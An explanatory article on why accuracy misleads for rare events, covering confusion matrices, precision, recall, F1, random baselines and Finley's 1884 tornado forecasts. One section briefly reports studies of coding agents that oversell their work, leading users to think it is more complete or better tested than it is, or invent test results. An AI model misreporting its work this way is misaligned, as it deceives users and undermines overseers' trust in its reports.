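# Why accuracy misleads when most examples contain no event, and how precision and random baselines correct it

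## The null class and the four counts behind every score

Event detection means marking where something of interest happens in a stream of data, such as a video, motion sensor readings, a weather record or a computer program's log. Whoever sets up the task cuts the stream into pieces called *examples*, such as frames, hours or single actions, and the detector labels each one. A label for something the detector should find is an *event class*, or positive class. The label for "nothing happened" is the *null class*, and it is usually the most common label.

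Detectors are hard to judge when nearly every example is null. Accuracy, the most familiar measure, is the share of answers that are right, and nearly all of those right answers are about null examples. Other measures treat null examples differently or ignore them, but all the common measures are calculated from the same four counts.

### Three null classes

Suppose the task is to identify which keys a player is pressing in each frame of a video game recording. The null class is the frames with no key pressed. In *TaskFrame*, Wang, Pu and colleagues (2026) counted the actions in 785,000 frames of people playing Minecraft and found no key press in 54.7% of them. Players were moving forward in 35.4% of frames and picking an item from the hotbar, the row of slots at the bottom of the screen, in only 0.3%.

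The size of the null class, though, depends on what the detector looks for and what counts as doing nothing. If a detector looks only for hotbar selections, all the walking joins the null class, which grows to 99.7% of frames. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), an earlier project that trained a model to play Minecraft, defines the null action as no key press and no mouse movement, and reports that it makes up 35% of people's actions in the game. A player who is only looking around is idle by the first definition but active by VPT's.

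Tornadoes are far rarer than key presses. Krocak and Brooks, in *Climatological Estimates of Hourly Tornado Probability for the United States*, used storm reports from 1954 to 2015 to estimate the hourly chance of a tornado above the weakest rating touching down within a grid box about 80 km across. On 15 May, that chance peaks at around 0.0008, or one hour in 1,250, at York, Nebraska, and at around 0.0005 at Lubbock, Texas. So even at the most likely time of day in tornado season, more than 99.9% of hours at these places belong to the null class.

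Developers who run AI agents face the same imbalance. A coding agent takes many actions, such as reading files, editing them and running tests, and a monitor that watches for misbehaviour should find nothing wrong with most of them. Measurements of how often agents misbehave tend to count whole sessions, which are easier to judge than single actions. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports severe overselling in 1.8% of 8,600 real coding-agent sessions, which a language model judged against written rubrics. Severe overselling means that the agent leads its user to believe the work is more complete or better tested than it is. A bad session may contain one bad action among hundreds of ordinary ones, so the share of bad actions is almost certainly lower.

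A looser definition gives a very different number. *Wink* (2026), a study of coding agents in everyday use, found misbehaviour in about 29% of recorded runs, using classifiers that also looked for failed tool calls and instructions the agent had not followed. The two studies cover different users and agents, so the definition may not explain the whole gap. Still, a failed tool call and an invented test result are different events, so a detector for one has a different null class from a detector for the other.

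In human activity recognition, which identifies what people are doing from sensors they wear, the null class is a catch-all for everything other than the activities of interest. *Beyond Confusion* (2024), a review of the field's standard datasets, lists null shares of 74% and 72% for two of them. *HARMES* (2026), a newer dataset, labels the short breaks between activities as null. Those breaks were mostly standing around and walking to the next task, so its team also recorded an hour of free-form activity from each participant to get a more varied background. The variety matters because null stretches can resemble the activities of interest. In the experiments of *Wearable-based behaviour interpolation for semi-supervised human activity recognition* (2024), methods scored much worse on a dataset when its null class was included than when it was removed.

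*Prevalence* (π), or the base rate, is the share of examples that contain an event. It is 1.8% for severe overselling and 0.08% for the worst May hour at York. Prevalence depends on how the data is divided into examples and how the event is defined, and editing the dataset changes it. Engineers often edit training data because a model learns little about a key that is almost never pressed in it. *Pixels to Keys* (Pillai, Prashnani and colleagues, 2026), which infers key presses from game video, used extra clips with rare keys for training but left the test recordings unchanged. The relevant prevalence for a test score is that of the test data.

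### The confusion matrix

Take a detector that runs over 10,000 time windows, which are short stretches of a recording, all of the same length. An event occurs in 200 of the windows, so π is 2%. The detector raises an alarm in 300 windows, and 120 of those alarms are right. With that, every window falls into one of four boxes:

| | Event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 120 true positives (TP) | 180 false positives (FP) | 300 |
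| No alarm | 80 false negatives (FN) | 9,620 true negatives (TN) | 9,700 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

This table is a *confusion matrix*. "Positive" and "negative" refer to the detector's output, and "true" and "false" to whether that output was correct. A false negative is an event that the detector missed, and a true negative is a window with no event that it correctly labeled negative.

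Different fields have different names for the boxes. Researchers at NOAA, the US weather agency, fill the same table for tornado warnings, minute by minute and grid point by grid point, and label the boxes hit, miss, false and correct null. They filter the correct nulls (true negatives) with an additional grid of radar reflectivity, presumably because clear sky far from any storm would otherwise inflate the count. Unlike the other three counts, the number of true negatives depends heavily on how much time and area without events the evaluator includes.

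The columns of the table also depend on a judgement about what happened. Krocak and Brooks relied on storm reports, and the 1.8% figure for overselling depends on a language model's labelling of transcripts. The scores are calculated as if these reference labels were correct, so if some are wrong, some of the detector's apparent errors will be labelling errors.

### From counts to measures

Each of the usual measures divides one or more of the four counts by the size of a larger group that contains them. N is the total number of examples.

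| Measure | Meaning | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence (π) | Share of examples that contain an event | (TP + FN) / N | 200 / 10,000 = 2% |
| Accuracy | Share of all examples with the correct label | (TP + TN) / N | 9,740 / 10,000 = 97.4% |
| Precision | Share of alarms that are real events | TP / (TP + FP) | 120 / 300 = 0.40 |
| Recall, or true positive rate | Share of real events that the detector finds | TP / (TP + FN) | 120 / 200 = 0.60 |
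| False positive rate | Share of null examples that set off an alarm | FP / (FP + TN) | 180 / 9,800 = 1.8% |
| Specificity | Share of null examples with no alarm | TN / (FP + TN) | 9,620 / 9,800 = 98.2% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 240 / 500 = 0.48 |

Precision is the fraction of alarms that are correct, and it matters to the person who has to answer them. Whoever suffers from a missed event cares about recall, the fraction of events the detector finds. A detector can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If there are 200 events and a detector raises a single, correct alarm, it has perfect precision but a recall of 0.005.

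F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean. It equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which simplifies to the formula in the table, and it stays close to the lower of the two values. For the detector with a single correct alarm, the ordinary average would look respectable at 0.50, while F1 is about 0.01.

Accuracy uses all four counts, and true negatives make up 9,620 of its 9,740 correct answers. Pillai and colleagues warn that labels for keys nobody is pressing can dominate the sum TP + TN and inflate accuracy. The false positive rate and specificity also use true negatives, and they carry the same information because specificity is one minus the false positive rate. Precision, recall and F1 do not use true negatives.

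A small change to the example makes the difference visible. Suppose someone adds 90,000 more quiet windows to the test, from nights when the sensor was lying in a drawer, and the detector raises no alarm in any of them. Accuracy climbs from 97.4% to 99.7%. The false positive rate drops to about a tenth of what it was. Precision, recall and F1 don't move at all, because the detector has found no more events and raised no more alarms. (If the added windows were harder and some of them set off false alarms, precision and F1 would fall.)

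Leaving out true negatives also has a drawback, since F1 doesn't count correct rejections of difficult quiet examples. Some other single scores, such as balanced accuracy and correlation-based scores, do count true negatives.

The false alarm ratio and the false positive rate are easy to confuse, and the mistake can be serious. In March 1884 Sergeant John Finley began issuing tornado forecasts twice a day for eighteen regions of the United States. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research group, lists 28 hits, 72 false alarms, 23 misses and 2,680 correct negatives. The forecasts were 96.6% accurate, with a precision of 0.28 and a recall of 0.55. Forecasters also report the false alarm ratio, the share of alarms that were false, which was 72% for Finley. His false positive rate was only 2.6%, because it divides the same 72 false alarms by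 all 2,752 occasions without a tornado. A reader who confuses the two will badly misjudge how often to believe a warning.

### Labels, scores and thresholds

The confusion matrix needs a *hard label*, a yes or no, for every example. Some detectors produce only hard labels. For instance, the judge in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* returns a yes or no for overselling, along with separate flags for tough calls and severe cases.

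Most detectors first compute a *score*, a number that rises with the evidence for an event, often a probability between 0 and 1. Every example whose score reaches a chosen *threshold* then becomes an alarm. Pillai and colleagues use a threshold of 0.5, so a key counts as pressed if the model gives it a probability of at least one half.

Moving the threshold changes the counts while the detector stays the same. For example, suppose five windows have scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only the 0.9 and 0.6 windows contain events. A threshold of 0.8 produces one correct alarm, so precision is 1.0 and recall is 0.5. Lowering it to 0.65 adds a false alarm, and precision falls to 0.5. At 0.5 the detector also catches the second event, which raises precision to 0.67 and recall to 1.0. Lowering a threshold can only add alarms, so recall and the false positive rate never fall, but precision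 can rise or fall.

A threshold of 0.5 can be a poor choice for rare events. If a forecast gives York a 5% chance of a tornado in the next hour, the risk is some sixty times the usual May peak, yet a threshold of 0.5 would turn the forecast into "no tornado". Other rules set the threshold by the alarms it produces. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), a paper on spotting failed runs by AI agents, sets the threshold so that 10% of trusted runs trigger a false alarm, then repeats the measurement at 5% and 20%. For real use, it recommends choosing the threshold by how many alerts an operations team can handle.

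The counts in the running example describe a detector at one threshold, and a different threshold would give different counts. At this threshold, the detector labels 97.4% of windows correctly, but it misses two in five events, and three in five of its alarms are false. Published results often report only accuracy. For example, Pillai and colleagues note that *Video PreTraining (VPT)* summarizes how well its model recovers key presses with a single accuracy of 90.6%. Because events are so rare, even a detector that never raised an alarm would be right most of the time, so 97.4% accuracy alone doesn't show that a detector is good.

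## How much accuracy silence earns

The simplest detector never raises an alarm. In the running example, this *always-null predictor* gets the 200 windows with events wrong and the other 9,800 right, so its accuracy is 98.0%. The real detector, which found 120 of the events, scores 97.4%. On any task, the always-null predictor's accuracy is 1 − π, because it gets every null example right and every event wrong. At York, Nebraska, in the most dangerous hour of a mid-May day, someone who never expects a tornado is right about 99.92% of the time.

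A predictor that finds some events can have a lower accuracy than one that finds none, which is called the *accuracy paradox*. An accuracy figure therefore means little without the prevalence of events. An accuracy of 97.4% would be impressive if half the windows contained events, but here it is lower than the accuracy of always predicting "no event".

### When a detector scores higher than silence

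The predictions of the detector and the always-null predictor differ only in the 300 windows where the detector raises an alarm. Each correct alarm gives the detector one more correct prediction than the always-null predictor, and each false alarm gives it one fewer. With 120 correct alarms and 180 false ones, the detector makes 60 fewer correct predictions over the 10,000 windows, so its accuracy is 0.6 percentage points lower.

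In symbols, the detector has TP + TN right answers, and the always-null predictor has one for every null example, or TN + FP. Subtracting the second from the first and dividing by N gives

accuracy − (1 − π) = (TP − FP) / N

So a detector is more accurate than silence only if its true positives outnumber its false positives, which means more than half of its alarms must be correct (a precision above 0.5). The detector in the running example has a precision of 0.40. Finding more events at that precision would lower its accuracy, because every two extra hits would come with three extra false alarms. A detector that raises only one alarm, and raises it correctly, beats silence with an accuracy of 98.01%, even though it misses 199 of the 200 events.

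Misses matter so little because events are such a small part of the data. Splitting accuracy by class makes the weights visible:

accuracy = π × recall + (1 − π) × specificity

The running detector's accuracy is 0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.982, or 0.974. Because recall has a weight of only 2%, finding all 80 missed events without any new false alarms would raise accuracy by just 0.8 points. If all 300 of the detector's alarms were wrong, its accuracy would still be 95.0%.

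Silence already scores 98%, so a good detector can add at most two points. It helps to measure the share of silence's errors that a detector removes. In *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026) tested a random forest, a standard classifier that combines many decision trees, on two public datasets. The first task was to predict which customers would say yes in a bank's marketing campaign, and the second was to predict which credit card holders would default. The model's accuracy was 90.3% on the first and 81.5% on the second. But only about 12% of the bank's customers said yes and about 22% of the card holders defaulted, so silence would score roughly 88% and 78%. In both cases the model removed only about a sixth of silence's errors.

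The same model scored 0.446 and 0.385 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, where random guessing gets about 0 and a perfect classifier gets 1. Liu and colleagues conclude that the results look strong partly because there are so many true negatives. That seems right, though the model is far from useless. It is more accurate than silence on both datasets, so more than half of its positive predictions must be correct.

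### Training and selecting for accuracy

Suppose a model estimates that a window contains an event with probability p. By that estimate, an alarm is correct with probability p and silence is correct with probability 1 − p. An alarm is therefore more likely to be correct only when p is above one half. The same holds in every window, so the way to get the highest possible accuracy is to stay silent unless an event is more likely than not.

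This condition is hard to meet when events are rare. If the detector's 300 alarms all look alike, each has a 40% chance of being right. That is twenty times the base rate, and whoever answers the alarms would surely want to know about those windows. Yet suppressing all 300 alarms would maximize accuracy, because each one is more likely to be wrong than right.

Alarms usually vary in score. Suppose 100 of the 300 have high scores, and 70 of those are correct. Raising the threshold to keep only those 100 would increase accuracy from 97.4% to 98.4% but reduce recall from 0.60 to 0.35. An engineer who compared the two thresholds by accuracy would choose the higher one. Similarly, a team that saves several versions of a model during training and picks the most accurate may end up with one that hardly ever raises an alarm.

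Most classifiers train by minimizing a penalty on their predicted probabilities rather than by maximizing accuracy, and a well-trained one can correctly give a window a 40% chance of containing an event. At the usual threshold of 0.5, that window raises no alarm, but lowering the threshold brings the alarm back. If a model has learned nothing useful about the events, lowering the threshold won't recover useful alarms.

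Some trained models score exactly what they would by always predicting the null class. *Alzheimer's Disease Brain Network Mining* (Moayedikia and Fin, 2025) compared methods for diagnosing cognitive impairment from brain scans and clinical data. Of the 289 people in the test set, 182 had normal cognition (the null class), so calling everyone normal would score 63.0%. A support vector machine, one of the standard methods, scored exactly 63.0% at each of six training budgets, from 5% to 90% of the available labels. Its Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.000 every time, most likely because it called everyone normal.

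The most accurate of the standard methods reached 71%. It recognized 181 of the 182 normal people and 23 of the 38 with dementia, but only 1 of the 58 with mild cognitive impairment. A clinic trying to catch that milder stage would learn almost nothing from the 71%. This dataset isn't even especially unbalanced, since more than a third of the people in the test had some impairment.

### Idle time

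After the 90,000 idle windows from the drawer are added to the running example, the detector has 99,740 right answers out of 100,000, and it earned 90,000 of them in the drawer. An evaluator could also go the other way and trim 9,000 quiet windows in which the detector raised no alarm:

| Windows in the test | Detector's accuracy | Always-null accuracy | Difference | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
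| 1,000 | 74.0% | 80.0% | −6.0 points | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 97.4% | 98.0% | −0.6 points | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 100,000 | 99.74% | 99.80% | −0.06 points | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Every row has the same detector, 300 alarms and 200 events. Longer idle recordings therefore increase the accuracy of any detector that raises no alarms during them, so accuracies from recordings with different amounts of idle time are not comparable.

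Comparing the detector's accuracy with that of silence is safer, but only up to a point. The detector always has 60 fewer right answers than silence, so it always scores lower, but the gap in accuracy shrinks as the total number of windows grows. A reader who sees 99.74% next to 99.80% could easily take the two for equal, even though the difference comes from 180 false alarms and 120 hits.

### Finley's tornado forecasts

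People have known about this problem since 1884, when Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of his tornado forecasts. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) tells the story in detail. From March to May, Finley studied the latest weather maps and declared conditions in each district favorable or unfavorable for tornadoes, usually for the next eight hours. He counted a favorable forecast as correct only if a funnel cloud clearly passed through the district during that time. He reported the percentage of correct forecasts by district and month, and the results looked superb. According to CAWCR, some districts had a perfect record for all three months.

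Finley never drew up a confusion matrix. The 96.6% that later authors quote comes from pooling his counts, which Murphy reprints for four sets of forecasts. The precision and the score for silence follow from them:

| Forecasts | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Correct nulls | Precision | Accuracy | Always "no tornado" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March, 8 hours | 6 | 37 | 7 | 721 | 0.14 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
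| April, 8 hours | 11 | 14 | 3 | 906 | 0.44 | 98.2% | 98.5% |
| May, 8 hours | 8 | 2 | 6 | 542 | 0.80 | 98.6% | 97.5% |
| May, 16 hours | 3 | 19 | 7 | 511 | 0.14 | 95.2% | 98.1% |
| All | 28 | 72 | 23 | 2,680 | 0.28 | 96.6% | 98.2% |

(The printed total for March is 774, but the counts add up to 771, which also fits the overall total of 2,803.) The precision rule holds in every row. Only the eight-hour forecasts for May were right more than half the time when they predicted a tornado, and only those forecasts were more accurate than never predicting one.

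Critics noticed this within weeks. Beh (2024), in *Looking Into the i of the Storm*, quotes a letter to *Science* in which someone signing only as "G" wrote that "an ignoramus in tornado studies can predict no tornadoes for a whole season" and still be right at least 95% of the time. G added that an expert's value lies in how much better they do than someone who knows nothing. Beh suspects that G was Grove Karl Gilbert, a geologist who published a fuller criticism that September.

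Finley had written that both kinds of forecast took careful study. Gilbert disagreed, and the opening of his article, reprinted by Halbert (2021) in *Library Series*, calls it a fallacy to lump correct forecasts of a rare event together with correct forecasts of a common one. He said anybody could match or beat Finley "without any study of the meteorological record" by predicting no tornadoes everywhere. He claimed this would work for each of the periods Finley had published, which was a slight overstatement, as the third row of the table shows. Over all the forecasts, always predicting no tornadoes gives an accuracy of 98.2%.

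Gilbert still thought the forecasts showed encouraging progress, and the counts support his view. A forecaster who issued 100 tornado warnings at random would have been right about twice, while Finley was right 28 times. Accuracy is a poor measure of this skill. Beh calculates that if all 25 of Finley's tornado forecasts for April had been wrong, his accuracy for the month would still have been 95.8%.

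Finley could even have raised his accuracy by discarding tornado forecasts at random. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, imagines him flipping a coin after each tornado forecast and keeping the forecast only if it lands heads. That would leave about 14 hits and 37 false alarms. Finley would lose half of his correct warnings, yet his accuracy would rise from 96.6% to 97.4%.

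The argument went on for years. Gilbert, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and the mathematician Myrick Doolittle each proposed a replacement for accuracy, but they disagreed about what had gone wrong. Gilbert blamed the failure to weight forecasts by difficulty. Doolittle, writing in 1888, thought it was a mistake to average the success rates of forecasts as different as "tornado" and "no tornado". Forecasters still use versions of all three scores. The German climatologist Wladimir Köppen preferred to compare what happened after each kind of forecast. A tornado followed 28% of Finley's tornado forecasts and fewer than 1% of his others, a ratio of about thirty to one.

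The meteorologist Henry Allen Hazen defended Finley, at least in part. His *Verification of Tornado Predictions* applied Gilbert's simpler score, which ignores correct forecasts of no tornado, to Finley's forecasts for June 1885. With 8 hits, 32 false alarms and 13 misses, the score was 15%. Hazen thought this far too harsh, because a tornado that touched down five miles outside the district Finley had named counted against him twice, as a false alarm in one district and a miss in the next. Giving partial credit for near misses raised the score to 49%.

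Hazen also wanted some credit for correct forecasts of no tornado, at least in districts next to a warning, where knowing that nothing will happen takes skill. He argued that the critics were treating a tornado as something that might strike on any day of the year, when the forecasts that mattered concerned perhaps fifty days on which tornadoes were very likely. His point is fair, because tornadoes are more prevalent on such days, so always forecasting no tornado scores lower and correct forecasts of no tornado are harder to make. But it doesn't justify the 96.6% figure, because Finley also counted all the easy days.

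The reference labels were also unreliable. Finley relied on about 800 reporting stations, which he said were too few, so some of his 72 false alarms may have been correct forecasts of tornadoes that nobody reported. More than 22 of them would have to be correct for his precision to exceed 50% and his accuracy to exceed that of never forecasting a tornado.

### When accuracy is the right measure

In the running example, the detector makes 260 errors (180 false alarms and 80 misses), while staying silent would produce 200. If every error does the same harm, silence is better and the detector's owner should switch it off.

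That reasoning is sound if a miss is as harmful as a false alarm and events are as common in the test as in use. Accuracy then ranks detectors by the total harm their errors cause. The first condition is realistic when, for example, a clerk later corrects every wrong label and each correction takes the same few seconds.

For most events people try to detect, a miss and a false alarm do unequal harm. Stephenson notes that missing a tornado generally does more damage than forecasting one that never comes. Nichols, whom Murphy quotes, concluded in 1890 that the more a correct warning is worth relative to the harm of a false one, the less likely an event needs to be to justify a warning.

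The precision rule can be extended to misses and false alarms that are not equally bad. Suppose a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm. Compared with silence, the detector prevents k units of harm for every true positive and adds 1 for every false positive. It does better than silence if k × TP is greater than FP, which is the same as a precision above 1 / (1 + k). With k = 1 the threshold is one half, as before. The detector in the running example beats silence once a miss is more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm, and Finley's forecasts as a whole do so once it is more than about 2.6 times as bad. If a missed tornado were ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would be about 0.09, and all four of Finley's sets would exceed it.

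This calculation assumes that a correct alarm prevents the whole loss and that people keep responding after many false alarms. The value of k also varies from person to person. Köppen similarly argued in 1893 that the same forecasts, with the same rate of success, could have very different value to different people.

Even when misses and false alarms matter equally, accuracy can mislead if events are more or less common in the test data than in real recordings. Suppose the running detector keeps its recall of 0.60 and its specificity of 98.2%, but the evaluator builds a test set in which half the windows contain events. The detector's accuracy there is 79%, compared with 50% for a detector that never reports an event. On real recordings, where 2% of windows contain events, the same detector makes more errors than one that never reports an event.

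## Building the trivial predictors a detector must beat

The always-null predictor is hard to beat on accuracy when events are rare, but its recall and F1 are zero, so a detector can beat it on both with a single correct alarm. A predictor that flags every example has perfect recall but low accuracy. An evaluator should therefore build several trivial predictors and, for each score, compare the detector with the best of them.

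Trivial predictors take very little work to build. For the random ones, formulas give the expected scores from the number of examples in the test set (M), the number of events among them (P) and the number of alarms the detector raised, without training or simulation. Predictors that depend on the time or order of the examples have no such formula, so the evaluator has to run them on the real labels and score their output with the same code used for the detector.

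| Predictor | Rule | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Always-null | Never raise an alarm | Accuracy that comes from quiet windows |
| Always-event | Raise an alarm every time | Recall and F1 that come from raising many alarms |
| Coin flip | Flag each example with probability one half | Scores that look good only because readers assume chance is zero |
| Guessing at the prevalence | Flag each example with probability π | Accuracy that comes from getting the proportions right |
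| Rate-matched random | Raise as many alarms as the detector, at random places | Alarms that are no better placed than chance |
| Shuffled predictions | Reassign the detector's own outputs to random examples | The same, plus faults in the scoring code |
| Same as the last label | Repeat the true label of the previous example | Scores that come from continuing an event already under way |
| Same as this hour usually | Flag the hours that had the most events in the training data | Scores that come from a daily routine |

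In the running example, the predictors that need only the three counts get these scores, which are averages where the predictor is random:

| Predictor | Alarms | Events caught | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-null | 0 | 0 | 98.0% | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| Always-event | 10,000 | 200 | 2.0% | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.039 |
| Coin flip | 5,000 | 100 | 50.0% | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.038 |
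| Guessing at the prevalence | 200 | 4 | 96.1% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| Rate-matched random | 300 | 6 | 95.1% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.024 |
| The detector | 300 | 120 | 97.4% | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.48 |

The rate-matched comparison is the most informative because both predictors raise 300 alarms. The detector catches 120 events, twenty times as many as the random predictor's 6, and the difference can only come from which examples each one flags.

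Guessing "event" at random with probability equal to the prevalence, π, is a poor baseline for accuracy. The guess is correct with probability π² + (1 − π)², the chance that guess and truth are both "event" plus the chance that both are "no event". Here that is 96.1%. The detector's accuracy is 97.4%, so an evaluator who ran only this baseline would report a success and miss that never reporting an event scores 98.0%. Klingwort, Leach and Burger (2026), in *Performance of models for monitoring sustainable development goals from remote sensing*, extend the formula to any number of classes by summing the squares of the class shares. With two classes at odds of nine to one, guessing this way is right 82% of the time, while always naming the common class is right 90% of the time.

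Shuffling predictions means randomly reassigning the detector's 10,000 outputs to the windows. On average, this gives the same counts as the rate-matched predictor. It also preserves the detector's numerical scores, which matters for measures that cover all thresholds. If shuffled predictions repeatedly reach a precision well above 2%, the scoring code has a bug or uses a lenient scoring rule.

### Expected scores under random flagging

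Suppose a predictor picks a share θ of the M examples at random and flags them. The number of events among its picks follows the *hypergeometric distribution*, which also describes how many red balls turn up in a random handful from an urn. Every event has a chance θ of being among the picks, so the average number of true positives is θP. The other counts follow by subtraction:

| | Event | No event |
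|---|---|---|
| Alarm | θP | θ(M − P) |
| No alarm | (1 − θ)P | (1 − θ)(M − P) |

For 300 random alarms, θ is 0.03, so they catch 6 events on average. More than 95% of random draws catch between 2 and 11 events, which makes catching 120 by chance extremely unlikely.

*The Dutch Draw* (Van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) derives the expected value of most common scores from these counts. Given the number of events and the number of alarms, the number of true positives determines the other three counts, and most scores are linear in the number of true positives. The expected value of each of these scores is therefore the score at the average number of true positives.

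On average, θP of the θM alarms are correct, so precision is π. Recall is θ and specificity is 1 − θ, so their mean, balanced accuracy, is always 0.5. The Matthews correlation is zero because its numerator, TP × TN − FP × FN, is zero at these average counts. Cohen's kappa is also zero because it subtracts the agreement expected from random labelling. The denominator of F1, 2TP + FP + FN, is the number of alarms plus the number of events, or θM + P. The numerator is 2θP, so F1 is 2θπ / (θ + π).

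| Score | Expected value | Best θ for rare events | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | θπ + (1 − θ)(1 − π) | 0 | 1 − π |
| Precision | π | any above 0 | π |
| Recall | θ | 1 | 1 |
| Specificity | 1 − θ | 0 | 1 |
| F1 | 2θπ / (θ + π) | 1 | 2π / (1 + π) |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.5 | any | 0.5 |
| Matthews correlation | 0 | any except 0 and 1 | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | any | 0 |

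The last three scores have a constant baseline, meaning that raising more or fewer random alarms doesn't change them on average. But a predictor that has learned nothing can improve its accuracy, recall, specificity or F1 just by changing how often it raises an alarm.

### The F1 floor

Expected F1 rises with θ all the way to 1, so the best random strategy for F1 is to flag everything. This baseline scores 2π / (1 + π), which is 0.039 when 2% of examples contain events, 0.18 at 10% and 0.67 at 50%. Van de Bijl and colleagues ask what an F1 of 0.8 means. If two thirds of the examples contain events, it may show no skill, because flagging everything also scores 0.8.

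Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that if a model's probabilities are accurate, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the highest F1 the model can reach. A detector whose best F1 is 0.48 should raise an alarm at a probability of 0.24, whereas maximizing accuracy would require 0.5. A model that has learned nothing and gives every window the base rate of 0.02 has a highest expected F1 of 0.039. Its best threshold is half of that, just under 0.02, so it raises an alarm for every window.

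They also ran into this in practice. Their system assigned subject labels to biomedical articles from a list of 26,853 and used a separate threshold for each label to maximize the average F1 across labels. For some rare labels the model had almost no useful information, possibly because a compression step had discarded rare words. The system then attached several of them, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test articles. The highest F1 for "Platypus" was below 0.0005. A detector for platypuses alone would obviously have failed, but one label's score hardly affected an average over thousands.

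With little data, tuning for F1 can also push the threshold the other way. Suppose a model that has learned nothing scores 1,000 windows, 20 of them with events. If the top-scoring window happens to contain an event, which has a 2% chance, flagging only that window gives an F1 of 0.095, more than twice the floor. The engineer would then choose a threshold that almost never raises an alarm, and the F1 would not carry over to new data. Lipton and colleagues place this risk below about (1 − π) / π² examples, which is 2,450 at a prevalence of 2%.

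### The Dutch Draw

Van de Bijl and colleagues generalize the table of expected scores into a method, the *Dutch Draw*. For a given measure and test set, it finds the θ with the highest expected score and uses that score as the baseline. For most measures, the best choice is to flag everything or nothing, or very nearly so. One exception is the geometric mean of recall and specificity, which is zero at both extremes. For that measure, a computer has to try each possible number of alarms.

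In the preprint version, van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues (2022) list baselines for eight public datasets. The F1 floor is 0.209 for Bank Marketing, where 11.7% of customers said yes, and 0.629 for Cleveland Heart Disease, where 45.9% of patients were ill. The preprint's text wrongly gives 0.629 as the floor for Bank Marketing, but the formula gives 2 × 0.117 / 1.117 = 0.209. Anyone who used the figure in the text would set the floor for the bank data three times too high and might reject a decent model.

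The floor depends on the test set, not the whole dataset. For the journal version, van de Bijl and colleagues set aside a random tenth of the heart patients for testing. By chance, 58.1% of that group were ill, which raised the floor from 0.629 to 0.735. A decision tree scored 0.727 and a nearest-neighbour method 0.710, both below the floor. Three other standard models scored above it, the best at 0.914.

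The paper calls an F1 score below the baseline a major warning sign and concludes that the tree should not be used. The warning is useful, but the tree had clearly learned something. Its balanced accuracy was 0.718, and its precision was 0.800 in a group where random alarms would get 0.581. The published scores are consistent with a tree that made 9 mistakes on 31 patients, while calling everyone ill would make 13. Any model with an adjustable threshold can reach the baseline F1 by lowering the threshold until it flags everything, so a score below the baseline shows that the threshold is bad for F1. Comparing the model with the rate-matched predictor shows whether it has learned anything.

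The same caution applies to the researchers' larger tests, in which they adapted six image-recognition models to detect 40 facial attributes in photographs of celebrities. For five attributes, including "big lips" and "narrow eyes", all six models scored below the F1 floor. For big lips, the floor was 0.493 and the best model reached 0.315. Vague labels or a poor threshold could be the cause, or the models could be weak because the researchers retrained only the last layer of each.

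They also checked accuracy on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, treating each category in turn as the event. Each category has 50 of the 50,000 images, so a predictor that never reports the event is 99.9% accurate. Each model scored below this baseline in some categories, from 43 to 112 depending on the model, and in 24 categories no model beat it. By the precision rule from the previous section, a score below the baseline means that fewer than half of the images the model assigned to the category belonged there.

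No rule that ignores the input can beat the best random draw on average, provided that the score does not depend on the order of the examples and the examples come in random order. Pries, van de Bijl and colleagues (2023) proved this in *The optimal input-independent baseline for binary classification*. Flagging every fiftieth window, for example, might do very well on one particular recording. But averaged over all possible orders of the windows, the score depends only on the number of alarms, and the Dutch Draw already uses the best number.

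The baseline has other limits. For recall it is 1, which no detector can beat, so only a rate-matched comparison makes sense. It is also an average, so a single random draw can beat it by luck, and the best of many draws usually will. Finally, it is only a pass mark and, as Van de Bijl and colleagues point out, doesn't measure how hard it was to get from the baseline to a given score. They suggest rescaling scores so that the baseline becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1, which would turn the running detector's F1 of 0.48 into 0.46. Where events are common the change is much larger, and the decision tree's 0.727 would become slightly negative.

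### Predictors for time series

Windows from a recording don't come in random order, so the optimality proof doesn't cover them. An event often spans several windows, and many kinds of events are more common at certain times of day. Simple rules can exploit both patterns without using the sensor data.

Suppose the 200 event windows in the running example form 20 episodes of ten consecutive windows each. A predictor that repeats the previous window's true label misses the first window of each episode and raises one false alarm just after each episode ends. It catches 180 of the 200 event windows with 20 false alarms, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.90. It scores far higher than the real detector, even though it never detects the start of an event.

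Whether repeating the previous window's label is a fair baseline depends on when the true labels become available. If someone confirms each window at once, a detector that can't beat this rule adds little to window-by-window scores. If labels arrive a day late, the predictor should repeat the label from a day earlier. In many applications nobody ever supplies labels, so the rule can't run in practice. It's still worth computing, because a high score shows that the test mostly rewards continuing an event and that the evaluator should score the starts of events separately.

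For the daily pattern, suppose half of the 200 events fall within one hour of the day, which contains about 417 of the windows. Flagging every window in that hour catches 100 events, with a precision of 0.24 and an F1 of 0.32. The detector's F1 of 0.48 is still better, but its lead over this rule is much smaller than its lead over random alarms, which score 0.024. An evaluator should choose the hour from training data, because picking the best hour from the test set would give the rule an unfair advantage.

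With a threshold of one half, the rule would produce no alarms for most rare events. It is better to rank the hours by how often events occurred in them and flag the highest-ranked hours until the number of alarms matches the detector's.

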